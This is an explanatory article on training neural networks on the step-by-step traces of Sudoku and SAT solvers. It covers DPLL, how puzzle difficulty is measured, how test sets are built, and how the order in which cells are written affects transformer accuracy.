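# Training neural networks on the steps of Sudoku and SAT solvers

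## Sudoku, SAT and the records that solvers leave

Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) are search problems. A few rules determine whether an answer is right, but finding it can take many wrong guesses. Programs called solvers tackle both, and they can save every step, including the guesses that fail, in a record called a trace. In recent years researchers have used traces as training text for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The network learns to write a trace one entry at a time, without a solver's help. Part of the appeal is that a short program can check every entry of a Sudoku trace, whereas nobody can mechanically check an argument in ordinary prose.

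### Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells arranged in nine rows and nine columns, and divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells already contain digits, called clues. The task is to fill the other cells with digits from 1 to 9 so that every row, column and box contains each digit exactly once. A proper puzzle has only one solution.

An empty cell's candidate set consists of the digits that do not yet appear in its row, column or box. If the row holds 1, 4 and 6, the column 2, 5 and 9, and the box 3 and 7, then only 8 remains and must go there. A cell with one remaining candidate is called a naked single. A hidden single is harder to spot because the cell still has several candidates, but it is the only cell in some row, column or box that can take a certain digit. Placing a digit removes it from the candidate sets of neighbouring cells, which may create new singles. Repeatedly drawing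 these forced conclusions, without guessing, is called constraint propagation.

Easy puzzles need nothing more. For a hard one, Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, worked through this grid:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | C7 | C8 | C9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4 |  |  |  |  |  | 8 |  | 5 |
| R2 |  | 3 |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |
| R3 |  |  |  | 7 |  |  |  |  |  |
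| R4 |  | 2 |  |  |  |  |  | 6 |  |
| R5 |  |  |  |  | 8 |  | 4 |  |  |
| R6 |  |  |  |  | 1 |  |  |  |  |
| R7 |  |  |  | 6 |  | 3 |  | 7 |  |
| R8 | 5 |  |  | 2 |  |  |  |  |  |
| R9 | 1 |  | 4 |  |  |  |  |  |  |

In the middle-left box (rows 4 to 6, columns 1 to 3), the 4 must go in row 6, column 2, or R6C2. Columns 1 and 3 and row 5 already contain a 4, which leaves only that cell empty. Similar reasoning puts a 3 at R8C3 and a 1 at R8C6. No singles remain after that, and 61 cells are still empty. By Norvig's count, there are about 4.6 × 10^38 ways to fill them from their candidate sets.

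Now the solver has to guess. It picks a cell with as few candidates as possible, because a guess between two digits is wrong half the time, while a guess among seven is wrong six times out of seven. R8C7 can hold only 6 or 9. Suppose the solver tries 9 and eventually finds a cell with no candidates left or a digit with nowhere to go. The 9 must be wrong, so the solver erases it and everything placed after it, then tries 6. This is called backtracking. Combined with propagation, it needs little search. For this puzzle, Norvig's program had to consider 25 possibilities and guess in only nine of the 61 open cells.

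Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on the traces of a solver of this kind. Their notation has one token, the smallest unit that the network reads or writes, for each possible placement: nine rows times nine columns times nine digits makes 729. A few more tokens do the bookkeeping. `[push]` opens a guess, `[pop]` abandons it and `[success]` ends the run. In this notation a trace for the grid above starts with the 17 clues and goes on like this:

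```
[R1C1=4] [R1C7=8] [R1C9=5] … [clues_end]
[R6C2=4] [R8C3=3] [R8C6=1]
[push] [R8C7=9] … [pop] [push] [R8C7=6] … [success]
```

The ellipsis after the 9 omits further guesses, pushes and pops as well as placements. Singles alone do not refute the 9, so the solver must guess again inside that branch before it can give the branch up. The trace does not print the board again at `[pop]`, so a person or network continuing it has to work out which of the earlier placements still stand.

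### SAT and the DPLL procedure

In SAT, the unknowns are variables that are each either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation (x1 or ¬x1, read "not x1"). A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. A formula is a list of clauses, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. In 3-SAT, no clause has more than three literals.

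A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. Checking one is quick, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sudoku can be written as a SAT problem by giving each of the 729 statements "this cell holds this digit" its own variable and expressing the rules as clauses.

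DPLL, the classic procedure for SAT, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland. It finds forced moves by unit propagation, the rule that when all but one literal of a clause are false, the last one must be true. This rule covers both kinds of singles in Sudoku. One clause lists the nine digits that a cell may hold, and once eight are ruled out, the ninth is a naked single. Another clause lists the nine cells of a row that may hold the 7, and once eight are ruled out, the ninth is a hidden single. When propagation stalls, DPLL guesses a value. If every literal in a clause becomes false, it goes back to the latest guess and reverses it.

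Here is a formula small enough to run by hand, with a letter for each clause:

- A: ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3
- B: ¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3
- C: ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x4
- D: ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x4
- E: x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3

The right-hand column gives the tokens a solver would write in the notation of *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024). A number means that variable is set to true, a minus sign before it means the variable is set to false, `D` marks the next assignment as a guess, and `[BT]` means backtrack.

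| Move | Reason | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Guess x1 true | No clause forces anything yet | `D 1` |
| Guess x2 true | E holds; A to D still have two open literals each | `D 2` |
| Set x4 true | C has only x4 left | `4` |
| Contradiction | Every literal of D is false | `[BT]` |
| Keep x1 true, set x2 false | x2 true has failed | `D 1 -2` |
| Set x3 true | A has only x3 left | `3` |
| Contradiction | Every literal of B is false | `[BT]` |
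| Set x1 false | With x1 true, both values of x2 have failed | `-1` |
| Guess x2 true | A to D hold; E needs x2 or x3 | `D 2` |
| Stop | Every clause holds | `SAT` |

The variables x3 and x4 never receive a final value, because nothing depends on them any more. Had the solver met a contradiction with no guess left to reverse, it would have written `UNSAT`. To make a training sequence, the formula goes in front, with each clause as a string of numbers closed by a 0, and after it comes the run:

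```
-1 2 3 0  -1 2 -3 0  -1 -2 4 0  -1 -2 -4 0  1 2 3 0
D 1 D 2 4 [BT] D 1 -2 3 [BT] -1 D 2 SAT
```

Pan and colleagues also put a marker at the start and another between the formula and the run. After each `[BT]`, the solver copies out the assignments that survive, so the current state is what follows the last `[BT]`. The Sudoku notation is shorter because it omits this copy, so the reader has to reconstruct the current state.

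A formula can have more than one correct trace. If the solver had begun by guessing x1 false, the trace would have been `D -1 D 2 SAT`, five tokens instead of fifteen. Pan and colleagues therefore check that each step of a generated trace is legal under the rules of DPLL, and do not require the trace to match a stored answer.

Most modern solvers use an extension of DPLL called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the 1990s. DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed, whereas CDCL works out the cause and adds it to the formula as a new clause. In the example, the clash between C and D shows that x1 and x2 cannot both be true, so CDCL adds ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2. The clash between A and B shows that x1 cannot be true while x2 is false. Together, these mean x1 must be false. Adding clauses saves no work on a formula this small, but on a large one it keeps the solver from running into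 the same contradiction in different parts of the search, which might otherwise happen thousands of times. It may also let the solver undo several guesses at once when the recent ones had no part in the failure. The traces of Pan and colleagues record DPLL, and their notation has no token for a clause added this way.

### Learning to predict the next token

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position collect information from other positions, and a small network then processes each vector separately. In a causal transformer, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the computation at the tenth token depends only on the first ten. After the last layer, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability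 of coming next. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

Training compares those probabilities with what the solver wrote. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the solver's token. This is zero when the network was certain and right, 0.69 when it gave the token even odds, and 4.6 when it gave it one chance in a hundred. The training program averages the penalty over a batch of many traces, slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to lower it, and repeats with the next batch. Kniazev and Fijalkow count the penalty only after `[clues_end]`, since the clues are given, and Pan and colleagues likewise leave out the formula.

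The penalty is not based on the rules of Sudoku, and the network gets no extra credit for finishing a puzzle. The penalty also can't always reach zero. In the grid above, three hidden singles are available right after `[clues_end]`, and Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver writes them in random order. The best a network can do is give each a probability of one third, for an average penalty of log 3, about 1.1. When there are several legal moves, a well-trained network will therefore spread its probability over them.

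During training, the network always continues a record that the solver wrote. After training, it gets only the clues or the formula. It chooses a token, adds it to its input and runs again until it writes `[success]` or `SAT`. A wrong digit stays in the input, and every later step builds on it.

### Why writing out the steps adds computation

One could train a network to print the solution at once, without a trace, but its fixed depth would limit it. Kniazev and Fijalkow's transformer has eight layers, however hard the puzzle is. Within one forward pass, a position can read only what the layer below has computed, so a conclusion that depends on a long chain of earlier conclusions has to be reached in eight rounds. Suppose a puzzle forces fifty placements, each of which becomes visible only after the one before. A network that writes a trace can make them one at a time, with a full forward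 pass for each, and can read its earlier placements in later passes.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, make this precise by treating a forward pass as a circuit of logic gates with a fixed number of layers. A longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Writing T tokens gives the network T passes in sequence, with the written tokens carrying results from each pass to the next. They tested the idea on a task with no shortcut, working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each item solved every length in the test. When the researchers erased those intermediate results before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, and networks trained without them failed once the list was too long for their depth. The content of the tokens matters because, by a theorem in the same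 paper, a network that writes filler instead of the steps can do no more than a fixed number of passes could.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

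These results concern inputs that grow without limit, but a Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so a large enough shallow network could in principle solve any puzzle in one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that a related limit on single-pass computation applies only to astronomically large inputs. The theorems therefore explain why written steps should help, but they do not prove that any particular puzzle needs them. SAT formulas do come in every size, but the number of steps becomes a problem, since DPLL may need exponentially more of them as the number of variables grows.

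A trace helps the network in two ways. It provides extra passes, and it shows what to compute in each of them. Showing the steps helps a good deal, but it also makes success hard to interpret. Suppose a transformer trained on the traces of ten-variable formulas writes flawless traces for ten-variable formulas it has never seen. It may have learned DPLL, which would also work on thirty variables but take longer. It may have learned a version that only works for about ten variables. Or it may be doing something else that produces the same tokens, such as finding the answer inside a forward pass and then writing the steps as it was trained to. All three would produce the same correct steps on ten variables, so testing at that size can't distinguish them.

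## Choosing instances and measuring how hard they are

A network's accuracy depends heavily on which puzzles it is tested on. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that solved 87% of their test puzzles (*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*). Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) reported that the same network solved 67% of a wider sample from the same source and 95% of an older collection (*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*). The gap between 87% and 67% arises because Shah and colleagues started with three million puzzles and dropped about 1.1 million that their own solver could not finish, so their test set held only puzzles the solver could finish.

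Hardness also affects what a correct answer shows about a network. If an instance needs no search, both a network that has learned to search and one that has learned a shortcut will solve it.

### Worst cases and typical cases

3-SAT is NP-complete, and so is Sudoku generalized to grids of any size. A fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. But NP-completeness is about the worst instances as the size grows without limit, so a particular 9×9 grid or 20-variable formula can still be easy.

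Most small random instances are easy. On random Sudokus, one well-chosen guess is nearly always enough. For SAT, Pan and colleagues proved that a trace in their notation never needs more than p × 2^(p+1) tokens, where p is the number of variables. On the random formulas they tested, the traces stayed under 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens. With 20 variables, the proven limit is about 42 million tokens and the observed one is about 485.

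### Sudoku: clues, techniques and guesses

The number of clues is the easiest measure of difficulty to compute, but a poor one. An exhaustive computer search by McGuire et al. (2012) found no proper puzzle with 16 clues, so 17 is the minimum. Puzzles with 17 clues are often easy, because when so few clues fix the whole solution, each must add information that the others lack, and this usually creates many forced moves. *Nerd Sniped*, t-dillon's account of writing a fast solver called Tdoku, reports that 45% of 17-clue puzzles can be solved with singles alone and that only 0.07% offer no single at the start.

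The same account gives the average number of guesses different solvers make. The basic solver in this table fills cells in reading order and checks only which digits the row, column and box still allow. The other, sk_bforce2, is among the fastest available and uses stronger deductions.

| Puzzle set | Guesses, basic solver | Guesses, sk_bforce2 | Solved without guessing by sk_bforce2 |
|---|---|---|---|
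| Easy Kaggle set, about 35 clues each | 54 | 0 | 100% |
| 17-clue puzzles | 22,231,849 | 1.0 | 73.8% |
| Magic Tour, 1,465 hard puzzles | 1,371,525 | 15.4 | 3.6% |
| Players' forum list, over 2 million puzzles | 191,717 | 103 | 0% |
| The forum's original list, 376 puzzles | 736,916 | 272 | 0% |

A count of guesses means little without the name of the solver. The 17-clue puzzles are almost the easiest set for sk_bforce2 but the hardest for the basic solver, because they contain many hidden singles, which the basic solver cannot detect. Small changes to a solver also affect the count. When t-dillon made the basic solver pick the cell with the fewest candidates, its average on the Magic Tour set fell from 1.4 million guesses to 647.

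People usually grade puzzles by the hardest technique they require. The solver of Shah and colleagues has seven techniques and tries the simpler ones first. Naked and hidden singles place a digit, while the other five only remove candidates. For example, if all the cells in a row that can still take a 1 lie in the same box, the locked candidate technique removes 1 from the other cells in that box. The grade depends on the list of techniques, since adding an eighth might solve a puzzle that the seven can't, without any guessing. *SUDOKUSAT*, by Henz and Truong, instead grades puzzles by which SAT rule for deriving new clauses solves them.

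Rating a puzzle by its hardest technique also misses part of what makes it difficult. In *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles by a Computational Model*, Pelánek used records of people solving some 2,000 puzzles and traced difficulty to the complexity of each step and how the steps depend on one another. A puzzle that offers ten singles at once is easier than one that offers only one single at every stage, though both need only singles. His best measure had a correlation of 0.95 with human performance.

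Someone training a network on traces will care more about guesses, because each wrong guess adds steps to the trace. But difficulty ratings based on guesses are also defined inconsistently. Shah and colleagues started with three million puzzles from a set that David Radcliffe put on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2020, with a difficulty rating for each puzzle. (This is not the easy set in the table.) They define the rating in one place as the maximum depth of the solver's stack of guesses, and in another as the average number of guesses. According to the dataset's own description, in a copy on the data platform OpenML (2022), the rating is based on the average depth of the search tree over ten attempts.

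Search depth and the number of guesses can differ greatly. A solver that tries three wrong digits in a cell, undoing each one before trying the next, and then finds the right digit has made four guesses but has never gone deeper than one. Ratings run up to 8.5, so the rating is more likely an average than a maximum, which would be a whole number. The OpenML copy also lists 43 puzzles as rated zero, meaning that simple scanning can solve them. This figure is probably 43 percent with the percent sign missing, because such puzzles are common.

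Another measure of difficulty is how close a puzzle is to being easy. A backdoor is a guess after which simple rules alone finish the instance. SudokuWiki's *A New Metric for Difficult Sudoku Puzzles* counts something very similar, the cells that each make a puzzle trivial once filled with the right digit. Of 7,494 17-clue puzzles that were not already trivial, only 16 had no such cell. A solver may still make many guesses on the other puzzles because it doesn't know which cell to try.

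### What is in Sudoku-Extreme

Many recent papers test on Sudoku-Extreme, which *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced. Its creators pooled 1,149,158 easy puzzles, including the easy Kaggle set and the 17-clue puzzles, with 3,104,157 hard ones from the Magic Tour and forum lists. They used 90% of the pool for training and 10% for testing, and made sure that no test puzzle was a training puzzle with its appearance changed but its logic intact, as happens when every 3 is swapped with every 7. The best-known version of the benchmark has only 1,000 training puzzles. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) reports a test set of 422,786 puzzles.

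The difficulty of these puzzles is measured by how often the Tdoku solver backtracks. It backtracks 22 times per benchmark puzzle on average, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles. The hard puzzles in the pool were included because enthusiasts had already listed them as hard, but about 27% of the pool is easy. If the easy puzzles need almost no backtracking and the benchmark has the same mix, the rest must average around 30 backtracks.

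Later papers describe the collection in ways that don't match the original account. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) states that it contains only puzzles with a human-solver rating of "extreme", and *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) puts its size at about 50,000. Because the collection mixes easy and hard puzzles, an overall score can hide large differences between them. According to the Hugging Face page *sudoku dit extreme 1k*, one small network solved 22.7% of the puzzles overall, but 75.2% of those rated 2 or below and 3.9% of those rated 10 or above.

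### SAT: variables, clauses and search

The number of variables limits how long a search can take, but many large formulas are easy. The ratio of clauses to variables is more informative. Researchers usually study random 3-SAT, where a generator builds each clause by picking three variables at random and negating each with probability one half. At a low ratio nearly every formula has a solution, and at a high ratio almost none does. The change becomes more abrupt as formulas grow, and for very large ones it happens at a ratio of about 4.26.

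Search is hardest near this threshold. With few clauses there are many solutions, and most guesses lead to one. With very many clauses, a wrong guess soon forces a contradiction. In between, a solver can go a long way down a wrong branch before it reaches a contradiction. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) measured this on 75-variable formulas with MiniSat, a CDCL solver. The median number of decisions (guesses) rose to a peak near 4.26 and then fell.

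For 20 variables, a ratio of 4.26 gives about 85 clauses. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 assignments. A random clause rules out the one assignment in eight that makes all three of its literals false. The expected number that survive all 85 clauses is

1,048,576 × (7/8)^85 ≈ 12.

A random 3-SAT formula with 20 variables has about 73,000 solutions on average if it has 20 clauses, and about 12 if it has 85. The average of 12 is misleading because some formulas have dozens of solutions and many have none. For formulas this small, the ratio of clauses to variables at which half have a solution is usually somewhat above 4.26, so it is better to estimate it by sampling than to assume that value.

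Such a formula takes 340 tokens in the notation of Pan and colleagues, which uses four tokens per clause. A program can try all million assignments in well under a second, so the formula is hard only relative to its size.

Counting a solver's decisions or conflicts (the contradictions it reaches) measures search directly, but the count depends on the solver, as in Sudoku. A network trained on DPLL traces has to write DPLL's steps, so the relevant count is DPLL's rather than that of a CDCL solver such as MiniSat.

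Backdoor size depends less on the order in which a solver guesses variables. For a satisfiable formula, it is the smallest number of variables that must be set correctly for unit propagation to solve the rest. In the earlier five-clause formula A to E, no single variable is enough, because after any one assignment every remaining clause still has at least two open literals. Setting x1 false and x2 true satisfies all five clauses, so the smallest backdoor has two variables. Finding backdoors takes trial and error, but small formulas require little computation. With 20 variables, there are 1,140 ways to choose three of them and eight ways to set each choice, so 9,120 runs of unit propagation are enough to find every backdoor of size three. For an unsatisfiable formula, every setting of the backdoor variables must lead to a contradiction through unit propagation.

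### Varying size and hardness separately

If a network trains on formulas with up to ten variables and fails on formulas with 20, all at a ratio of 4.26, any of three changes could be the cause. The formulas have doubled in length, from about 170 tokens to 340. By Pan and colleagues' estimate, the limit on trace length has grown from about 140 tokens to 485. Some variable names may also be new to the network.

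Pan and colleagues renumber variables at random, so that a network trained on ten-variable formulas has still seen all 20 names. A tester can separate the effects of length and search by adding formulas that are long but easy. A formula with 40 variables and 80 clauses takes 320 tokens, about as many as the hard 20-variable one, but with only two clauses per variable a solver rarely has to backtrack. If a network that knows all 40 names fails on it, the cause is probably not search. Search is the likely cause if the network solves this formula but fails on the 20-variable one.

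Ordinary Sudoku has less room for this. An experiment on 9×9 puzzles can vary hardness, but has nothing to report about larger grids.

### Getting the answer without solving

If a test set mixes formulas that have 3 clauses per variable with formulas that have 6, a program can get nearly every answer right by labeling the first kind satisfiable and the second unsatisfiable. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found the same weakness in logic problems written as English sentences. Outside a narrow band of ratios, the number of sentences relative to the number of nouns or verbs often revealed the answer.

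Networks do learn such shortcuts. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Honghua Zhang et al., 2022) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on puzzles made of facts, if-then rules and a question. The puzzles were sampled in two ways from the same set of possible puzzles. BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles sampled the same way as its training data, but much worse on those sampled the other way. A correct method of reasoning would have worked on both. BERT could use the number of rules as a clue, because a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have one that proves the statement in question. It answered without writing any steps, so the result may not apply to networks trained on traces.

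Pan and colleagues designed their test sets with this problem in mind. They kept the number of clauses between 4.1 and 4.4 per variable, which makes the ratio nearly useless as a clue, and sampled formulas in three ways. The random set draws each clause independently. The skewed set favours some variables over others, and prefers one sign for each. The marginal set consists of pairs that differ in a single literal, where one formula has a solution and the other does not. Here is a pair with two literals per clause:

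- Unsatisfiable: (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ ¬x2), (¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2)
- Satisfiable: (x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ ¬x2), (¬x1 ∨ x2), (x1 ∨ ¬x2)

Changing ¬x1 to x1 in the last clause allows both variables to be true. In a formula with 85 clauses, this change would affect only one of 255 literals, so the two formulas would look almost the same in any statistical summary.

Such pairs can be made by adding random clauses to a formula one at a time until it becomes unsatisfiable, then flipping any one literal in the last clause. Every solution the formula had before that clause was added must make all the clause's literals false, or it would still be a solution. Flipping one literal therefore makes the clause true under all of those solutions, so the formula is satisfiable again. Pairs whose ratio falls outside the chosen range can be thrown away.

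Scoring can also use the pairs. If each formula counts separately, a network that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% on a marginal set. Zhang, Chen and Chen give credit only when both answers in a pair are right, so that network gets 0% and one that answers at random gets about 25%.

### Language models across the threshold

The same threshold can be used to test general language models, which were not trained specifically on solver traces. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 formulas with one to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11, presented either as lists of numbers or as a puzzle about choosing food that suits a group of people. The model had to find a satisfying assignment or state that none existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy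 dropped to around 10% in the hard region, even though a ten-variable formula has only 1,024 assignments to check.

DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, was the exception, doing better in the hard region than the other models did in the easy ones. The other models were also more accurate on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number. This is consistent with R1 searching for a solution, although it often failed to find one even when it correctly answered that one existed.

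In 2026, Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on much larger formulas. They made 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Many models got high scores at low ratios by calling nearly everything satisfiable. The researchers also asked each model how many guesses it had made. The reported counts did not peak near a ratio of 4.26 as MiniSat's did, so they can't replace a solver's counts. GPT-5 did well on small formulas but got worse as they grew, and performance across the models was very limited above about 25 variables. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test models than for judging what current ones can do.

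### Building a test set

1. Write down the generator in full. Giannoulis and colleagues give theirs in a sentence: pick one of the roughly 6.7 × 10^21 complete Sudoku boards uniformly at random, then go through the cells in random order and erase each digit unless doing so would allow a second solution.
2. Check every label with a complete solver, meaning one that always finds a solution or proves that there is none. For Sudoku, check that the solution is unique.
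3. Remove test puzzles that are relabelled or rearranged copies of training puzzles.
4. Measure hardness with a named solver, including its version and settings. Record the number of guesses and the length of the trace, and average over several runs if the solver makes random choices.
5. For SAT, fill a grid of sizes and ratios, with the same number of formulas in each combination. Report each combination separately. With 2,000 formulas and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points; with 100, it is 3.
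6. Add marginal pairs near the threshold and score them as pairs. Run some crude baselines on the whole set, such as always answering "satisfiable" or looking only at the ratio.
7. Keep at least one set from a distribution that played no part in training.

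## The order in which cells are written down

A Sudoku has the same solution whichever cell is filled first, but some cells are much harder to fill early than others. In Norvig's hard grid, the first empty cell in reading order is R1C2. Its candidates are 1, 6, 7 and 9, and choosing between them takes most of the work of solving the puzzle. The 4 at R6C2 can be found by checking one box. If a training sequence starts with R1C2, the network has to produce that digit with no earlier steps to help it. Starting with R6C2 makes the first step easy and leaves the 4 available for the next one.

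### Three orders for the same puzzles

Shah and colleagues measured how much the order of the cells matters. They trained on 1.8 million of the 1.9 million puzzles that their seven-strategy solver could finish, and kept the rest for testing. Their transformer had eight layers and 42 million weights, and followed the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. It read and wrote each cell as three tokens for row, column and digit, so a 4 at R6C2 was `6 2 4`. The clues came first, followed by the empty cells with their digits in reading order from the top left, in random order, or in solver order, the order in which the solver had filled them.

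The solver tries simpler strategies first, so cells that naked or hidden singles can settle come early. When no singles are left, it turns to the other five strategies, which only cross out candidates. In a naked pair, for example, two cells in a row can each hold only 3 or 7, so no other cell in that row can hold either digit. An XY-wing starts from a cell that can hold only X or Y, with one neighbour that can hold only X or Z and another that can hold only Y or Z. Whichever digit the first cell takes, one of the neighbours must be Z, so any other cell that shares a row, column or box with both neighbours can't be Z.

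The training sequences list only the placements. When an XY-wing makes the next placement possible, the sequence contains no token for the wing, so the network has to compute the elimination within its forward passes.

Shah and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if every digit was right, whatever order the network wrote them in.

| Order in training | Board accuracy | Cell accuracy | Cell accuracy when the solver names each cell |
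|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1% | about 52% | 54.57% |
| Reading order | 7.2% | 58.64% | not tested |
| Solver order | 87.18% | 94.23% | 99.02% |

These averages imply that, under all three orders, a board the network gets wrong has nearly half of its empty cells wrong. Solver order hardly changes that proportion, but it cuts the share of boards that fail from 93% or more to about 13%. One wrong digit tends to cause others. Shah and colleagues found that the first mistake usually came early, while most of the board was still empty, and that mistakes then accumulated towards the end.

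### Finding a cell and filling it

Each move consists of choosing a cell and working out its digit, and in the three-token format the training penalty has a separate share for each. In reading order, the row and column tokens are trivial to predict because the next cell is always the next empty one. In random order with 50 empty cells, the network can at best give each cell a probability of one in 50, for a penalty of log 50, or about 3.9, however long it trains. Solver order is the only one of the three in which the network lowers this penalty by learning where a deduction is available.

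The order also changes what the network learns from the digit tokens. In solver order, each digit can be deduced from the board using one of the seven strategies, sometimes after a few eliminations. In the other two orders, many digits can't be deduced without first solving much of the puzzle.

The last column of the table shows how well the networks choose digits when the solver chooses the cells. At each step, the researchers gave the solver the current board, took the cell it would fill next, and fed that row and column to the network, which then wrote the digit. They left out the network trained in reading order because its training had never required it to use the position tokens.

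With these hints, the solver-order network's cell accuracy rose from 94.23% to 99.02%, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong cell. In one example, it tried to fill a cell whose digit it couldn't yet work out while an easy cell was open elsewhere. The hint reveals slightly more than a location, since it also shows that the digit can now be worked out. The random-order network gained only about three points. It had trained on cells of every difficulty and had not learned to fill even the easy ones reliably.

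Shah and colleagues also found that the solver-order network missed more of the easy cells that depended on a box than of those that depended on a row or column. The tokens give a cell's row and column, but the network has to work out the box from these. The researchers suggested adding the box number to the input but left testing this to others.

### Beam search

Normally the program takes the most probable token at each step and never changes it. Beam search keeps several unfinished sequences. At each step it extends each one by a token, multiplies the token probabilities along each sequence, and keeps the few most probable sequences. The number it keeps is the beam width.

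Suppose the network gives probability 0.5 to writing cell A next and 0.4 to cell B. A's digit isn't settled yet, so the network's best digit for A gets only 0.5, while its best digit for B gets 0.99. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, picks A and ends up with a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A beam of width 2 keeps both cells long enough to compare this with 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.40, so it picks B, because the network's uncertainty about A's digit counts against choosing A.

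The hints had exposed this kind of mistake, and beam search corrected much of it. Board accuracy rose from 87.18% to 91.36% with a width of 3 and to 94.21% with a width of 5. Cell accuracy at width 5 was 98.03%, close to the figure with hints, without help from a solver. Shah and colleagues put the increase in computation at a factor of the width squared. Beam search relies on the network's own probabilities and never checks the rules of Sudoku, and it can't return to a sequence it has dropped.

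### Zebra puzzles

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on Zebra puzzles, also called Einstein's riddle, to see whether the result was specific to Sudoku. Each puzzle has several people in a row, and the task is to work out from clues each person's name, house, drink and so on. They generated about 320,000 puzzles, each with three to six people and three to six attributes. Their solver looks for a deduction from a single clue, then from two clues together, then from three.

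Solver order again did best, with 91.17% of puzzles fully correct, or 92.04% with a beam search of width 5. Random order gave almost no correct solutions, but a fixed order that filled in one attribute for everybody before starting the next reached 79.36%.

The three-person example from Shah and colleagues shows why a fixed order can work here. A clue puts Rose first. To decide whether Ali or Randy comes second, the network has to work out that the drinks go in the order beer, orange juice, coffee. Randy doesn't drink orange juice, so he is third. If the names are written first, the network must do this reasoning before it has written any drinks, but the chain is short. Shah and colleagues suspect that the small puzzles in their test set account for the high score. If so, how much a bad order hurts depends on how much reasoning it forces into each forward pass, and that is far more in a Sudoku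 with 50 or more empty cells.

### Networks that choose their own order

Shah and colleagues concluded that transformers fail to learn Sudoku unless they are trained on the solver's sequence of steps. About five months later, Kulin Shah and other researchers reported an exception in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025). They trained a masked diffusion model on the same puzzles with no information about order, and it solved 89.49% of the same test set.

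A masked diffusion model trains on completed grids in which a program has hidden randomly chosen cells. The network predicts all the hidden cells at once from the visible ones. Its attention runs in both directions, so it has no built-in order for filling the cells. To solve a puzzle, the program treats the empty cells as hidden, gets the network's probabilities for all of them, fills in one or a few, and runs the network again on the fuller board.

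The program can therefore decide at each round which cells to fill. Kim and colleagues tried three rules on one trained network with 6 million weights. Picking cells at random solved 6.88% of puzzles. Picking the cell whose most probable digit had the highest probability solved 18.51%. Picking the cell with the largest margin, the difference in probability between its two most probable digits, solved 89.49%.

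The last two rules usually agree but can differ when the network gives two digits in a cell similar probabilities. Suppose it gives one cell probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 for two digits, and another cell 0.48 for one digit and no more than 0.08 for any other. The highest-probability rule picks the first cell, even though its two leading digits are almost equally likely, while the margin rule picks the second.

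Kim and colleagues compared their masked diffusion model's 89.49% with the 87.18% of the solver-order network, which had seven times as many weights. That comparison leaves out beam search, and the older network reached 94.21% with it. On Zebra puzzles, the masked diffusion model scored 98.3% under the margin rule, while the solver-order network scored 92.04% with beam search.

The original claim has held up better for causal transformers, in which each position has access only to earlier ones. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trained several kinds of network with equal numbers of weights on Sudoku. The causal ones, which were not given a solver's order, stayed at 0% throughout training. Masked diffusion solved nearly every puzzle, as did a hybrid that split the answer into blocks, started with the block it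 was most certain about, and wrote each block from left to right. A version that worked through the rows from top to bottom, filling the cells within each row by diffusion, levelled off at about 85%.

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes causal models' weakness at Sudoku to sequential prediction and the errors it passes on. This can't be the whole explanation, since Shah and colleagues' causal network wrote its answers one token at a time and solved most puzzles. Scores also varied widely among the causal language models without special Sudoku training in the 2026 paper's own comparison. One with 8 billion weights scored 0, and one with 80 billion scored 63.

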